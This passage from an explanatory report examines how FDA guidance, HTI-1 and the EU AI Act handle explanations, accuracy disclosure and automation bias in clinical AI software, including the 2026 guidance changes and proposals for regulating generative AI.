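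By contrast, a tool that suggests treatments for kidney failure passes because it shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a practice guideline. A clinician can check that match. A list of influential factors from a complex model is harder to check, and the FDA's recommendations for this test do not include showing that such a list is faithful to the model.

The fourth test is therefore the closest American law comes to requiring local explanations, although developers may use other methods if clinicians can still review the basis for the advice. It rests on the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis will use their own judgement, and Jabbour and colleagues' heatmap experiment gives some reason to doubt this. The legal test depends on what the developer intends, and the FDA says only that some developers may need to test usability. Developers do not have to show that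 clinicians catch more wrong recommendations when they can see the reasons.

This gives developers a reason to add explanations, whether or not those explanations protect patients. If a tool passes the other three tests, a clear account of its reasoning can exempt it from FDA review, so the agency will not check its accuracy before hospitals use it. People who think validated accuracy is enough would probably prefer to require proof of accuracy and leave explanations to the developer.

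### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026. It reissued the guidance on 29 January with one correction, deleting a leftover reference to time-critical decisions that did not match the earlier changes.

Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer a list of options to pass the third test. The first main change is that the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. An example is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

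Law firms describe this change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) treats such software as potentially exempt from the definition of a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the FDA has kept its interpretation of the law and changed only its enforcement. The guidance supports Covington's reading, because it still states that software giving a specific output or directive fails the third test. The FDA could therefore start enforcing the rules again without a change in the law. Covington adds that the agency has not defined "clinically appropriate".

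Dropping the requirement for a list may not reduce patients' protection much. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses followed the model's wrong first suggestion more often than those who saw only one.

The second change concerns risk scores. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) reports that, under the earlier guidance, a risk score for a specific disease failed the third test. The new guidance allows some scores through enforcement discretion, such as one that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same tool would stay under FDA oversight if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours or used genetic data with no established relevance.

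The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth test. It argues that people in a hurry rely more on automated advice because they lack time to consider anything else. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the test, however good its explanations are. The guidance lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, so showing the factors behind a sepsis alert would not exempt the software.

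Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA's only citation on automation bias is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. A later experiment by Rosbach and colleagues partly supports the FDA. Under time pressure, pathology staff moved further towards the AI's estimates, but they did not abandon correct answers more often. The FDA also has not defined what makes a decision time-critical.

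The FDA guidance includes "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer might need to describe, so Covington's description of it as silent on AI is slightly too strong. The FDA also expects a plain-language account of the basis for a recommendation, however complex the software is. But the guidance does not explain how a developer could give one for a neural network whose calculation nobody can follow.

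### Why image tools are devices whatever they explain

Software that analyses a medical image fails the first test for exemption, so it is a device even if it explains its output. This includes AI that reads chest X-rays, mammograms, skin photographs and scanned pathology slides. A tool that gives the doctor a ranked list of possible diagnoses to choose from is also a device if it produces the list from an image.

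The test depends more on the software's input than on its advice. Software that reads a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a diagnosis may not face enforcement. If it also analyses the scan to produce those findings, it comes under FDA oversight, even if the final text is identical. This may be partly because a radiologist who wrote the findings has already interpreted the image and can check the summary against them. The FDA also notes that products that analyse images have been classed as devices for many years.

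Adding a heatmap does not change whether an imaging tool needs FDA review. Babic and colleagues noted that this review has usually not included a clinical trial.

### What the FDA wants to know about AI devices

Regulators treat explanations as useful but optional for software that is a medical device. In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued voluntary joint principles, which the FDA published as *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. They recommend telling users how a model reached an output "when this information is available and easily understood". A developer of an opaque network could reasonably say that the information is neither available nor easily understood. The principles put fewer conditions on sharing general information, such as performance, known biases, ways the model can fail,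 and groups of patients missing from the data. They also recommend giving confidence intervals for outputs.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft from January of that year, is much more detailed. It recommends that a device's labelling, which includes the user manual, should describe:

- the model's inputs, outputs and general design
- the sources, size and demographic make-up of the training data
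- accuracy with confidence intervals, including results for subgroups such as age, sex, hospital site and type of equipment
- known limitations, including rare forms of a disease that the training data barely covered.

In its draft, the FDA says that labelling should explain any heatmap or other visualisation a tool displays, but it does not ask developers to include one. It warns that explanation tools can "significantly mislead users" if developers do not design and test them well for their intended users. This warning fits the experimental evidence better than the assumption behind the fourth test for exempt software. But the FDA asks only for "appropriate testing". A company might satisfy that by showing that radiologists understand a heatmap, without checking whether seeing it helps them catch more of the AI's errors.

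The FDA also accepts that some neural networks may be impossible to explain well enough for users to verify their recommendations. It therefore suggests checking whether users can find, understand and apply the information they need. It adds that if a device performs badly in one group of patients, a warning alone may not control the risk.

Some of the draft's reasons for transparency are less convincing because the evidence behind them doesn't show that patients are safer. The FDA cites research in which model cards (short standardised summaries of a model) increased users' trust, and evidence that such information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device.

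The draft's advice on rejected images matters for systems that refer uncertain cases. Some software discards low-quality images before making a diagnosis, and the FDA warns that these may be difficult cases. Suppose a model is right about 95% of 900 easy images and 50% of 100 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 90.5%. If a quality filter removes 80 of the hard images, accuracy on the remaining 920 rises to 94.0%, although the model has not improved. The FDA recommends reporting how many images the software rejects and recalculating accuracy with all of them counted as wrong, which here would give 86.5%. Without these figures, a hospital could overestimate how well the software reads difficult images.

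The draft has no legal force. In October 2026, the FDA listed a final version among its top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### Proposals for generative AI

Generative AI makes independent review harder because it can give different answers to the same question and can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. An official told MedTech Dive that, by autumn 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI.

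On 18 August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. It stressed that the paper was neither guidance nor a policy proposal. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a framework that ranks risk by what the software does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The lowest level of activity is giving information without directing anyone, and the highest is acting autonomously.

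Most of the paper's ideas concern proof of accuracy. The FDA compares the process to the training and licensing of doctors. A device would first undergo standard tests of clinical knowledge and safety, and might then go through a clinical check. This could include a "shadow" period, in which the software runs on real patients' data without affecting their care. Shadow testing would reveal the software's errors but not whether clinicians would catch them, since no clinician would be acting on its advice. The paper's other options include prospective studies, which could measure how often clinicians catch the errors.

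The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The arrangement would depend on someone noticing when performance declined. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should be responsible for keeping their products working well but that "that's not always happening".

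Many products will run on a model from another company. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the device manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished product. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA a file about the model, which device makers could cite with permission. The FDA would keep the file confidential, so it would help reviewers but give hospitals no information.

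Covington also notes that the paper leaves open which generative tools are devices. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are concentrating on administrative tools and other uses outside FDA rules until the agency clarifies what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

### Rules for health-record software

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers certified electronic health-record software, whether or not the FDA regulates its predictions. Since January 2025, developers have had to give users access to 31 items of information about each predictive model they supply, including its purpose, inputs, training data, and tests of validity and fairness. These items describe the model as a whole, and the rule does not require developers to explain an individual patient's score or meet a minimum accuracy.

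Such information could still be valuable to a hospital that uses a sepsis score. A list of inputs would have shown buyers of the first Epic model that it used antibiotic orders. In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these requirements as part of a broader effort to reduce its certification rules.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if an independent body has to assess the device before sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation usually requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

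Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The systems' instructions must cover accuracy and known risks, but information that helps explain an output is required only "where applicable". Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI, but this right generally doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

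Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. A warning in the manual and a training session might largely satisfy the awareness requirement, but awareness may not be enough to prevent overreliance. Physicians with training in AI still did worse with flawed advice from a language model than with error-free advice.

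The Act is meant to work alongside device law, so that one assessment can cover both and manufacturers can combine their paperwork. As passed, it applies the high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as 2 August 2028. In December 2025, it proposed a larger change: most of these duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices and would be left to be incorporated through device law.

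The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The MHRA regulates diagnostic AI under general device regulations from 2002, which contain no specific duty to explain an output. Its position on explanations is closest to the joint 2024 principles, under which a model's logic should be shared when available. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

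### What the public summaries leave out

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most devices it authorises, and researchers have used these summaries to measure how much manufacturers disclose. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 summaries for details about the model, its data and its performance, and the average was 3.3 out of 17. These scores do not show which details are missing, which matters because a hospital needs accuracy figures much more than the name of the network design.

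Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that of the summaries for 691 devices, 46.7% omitted the study design and 53.3% omitted the training sample size. These groups can overlap, even though the percentages add up to 100%. Without the study design, a reader cannot tell whether an accuracy figure comes from old records or from patients in a clinic. The size of the training set matters less to a hospital that has good results from outside testing.

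Evidence of benefit to patients is scarcer still. In a count of 1,357 AI devices, only three had been tested on patient outcomes.

Regulators and manufacturers can fairly reply that a public summary contains only part of the full submission. Under the 2025 draft, the FDA would receive descriptions of the user interface, the data, the risk assessment and the test protocols, while the public version would leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A sample size missing from the summary does not mean that the company withheld it from the FDA or that the device is inaccurate. Many summaries are written mainly to show that a device is equivalent to an earlier one, and some manufacturers can file a statement instead of a summary. Hospitals that buy a device may learn more from its labelling, which these studies did not score.

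But a hospital comparing products before buying, or a researcher looking for weaknesses across many devices, may have only the summaries. The American Medical Association told MedTech Dive it was disappointed that the FDA had not mandated transparency for AI devices. The 2025 draft would improve the summaries by adding the type of model, the size and source of its datasets, patient demographics and the statistical confidence of predictions. Its list does not include how often clinicians catch the device's errors, with or without an on-screen explanation.
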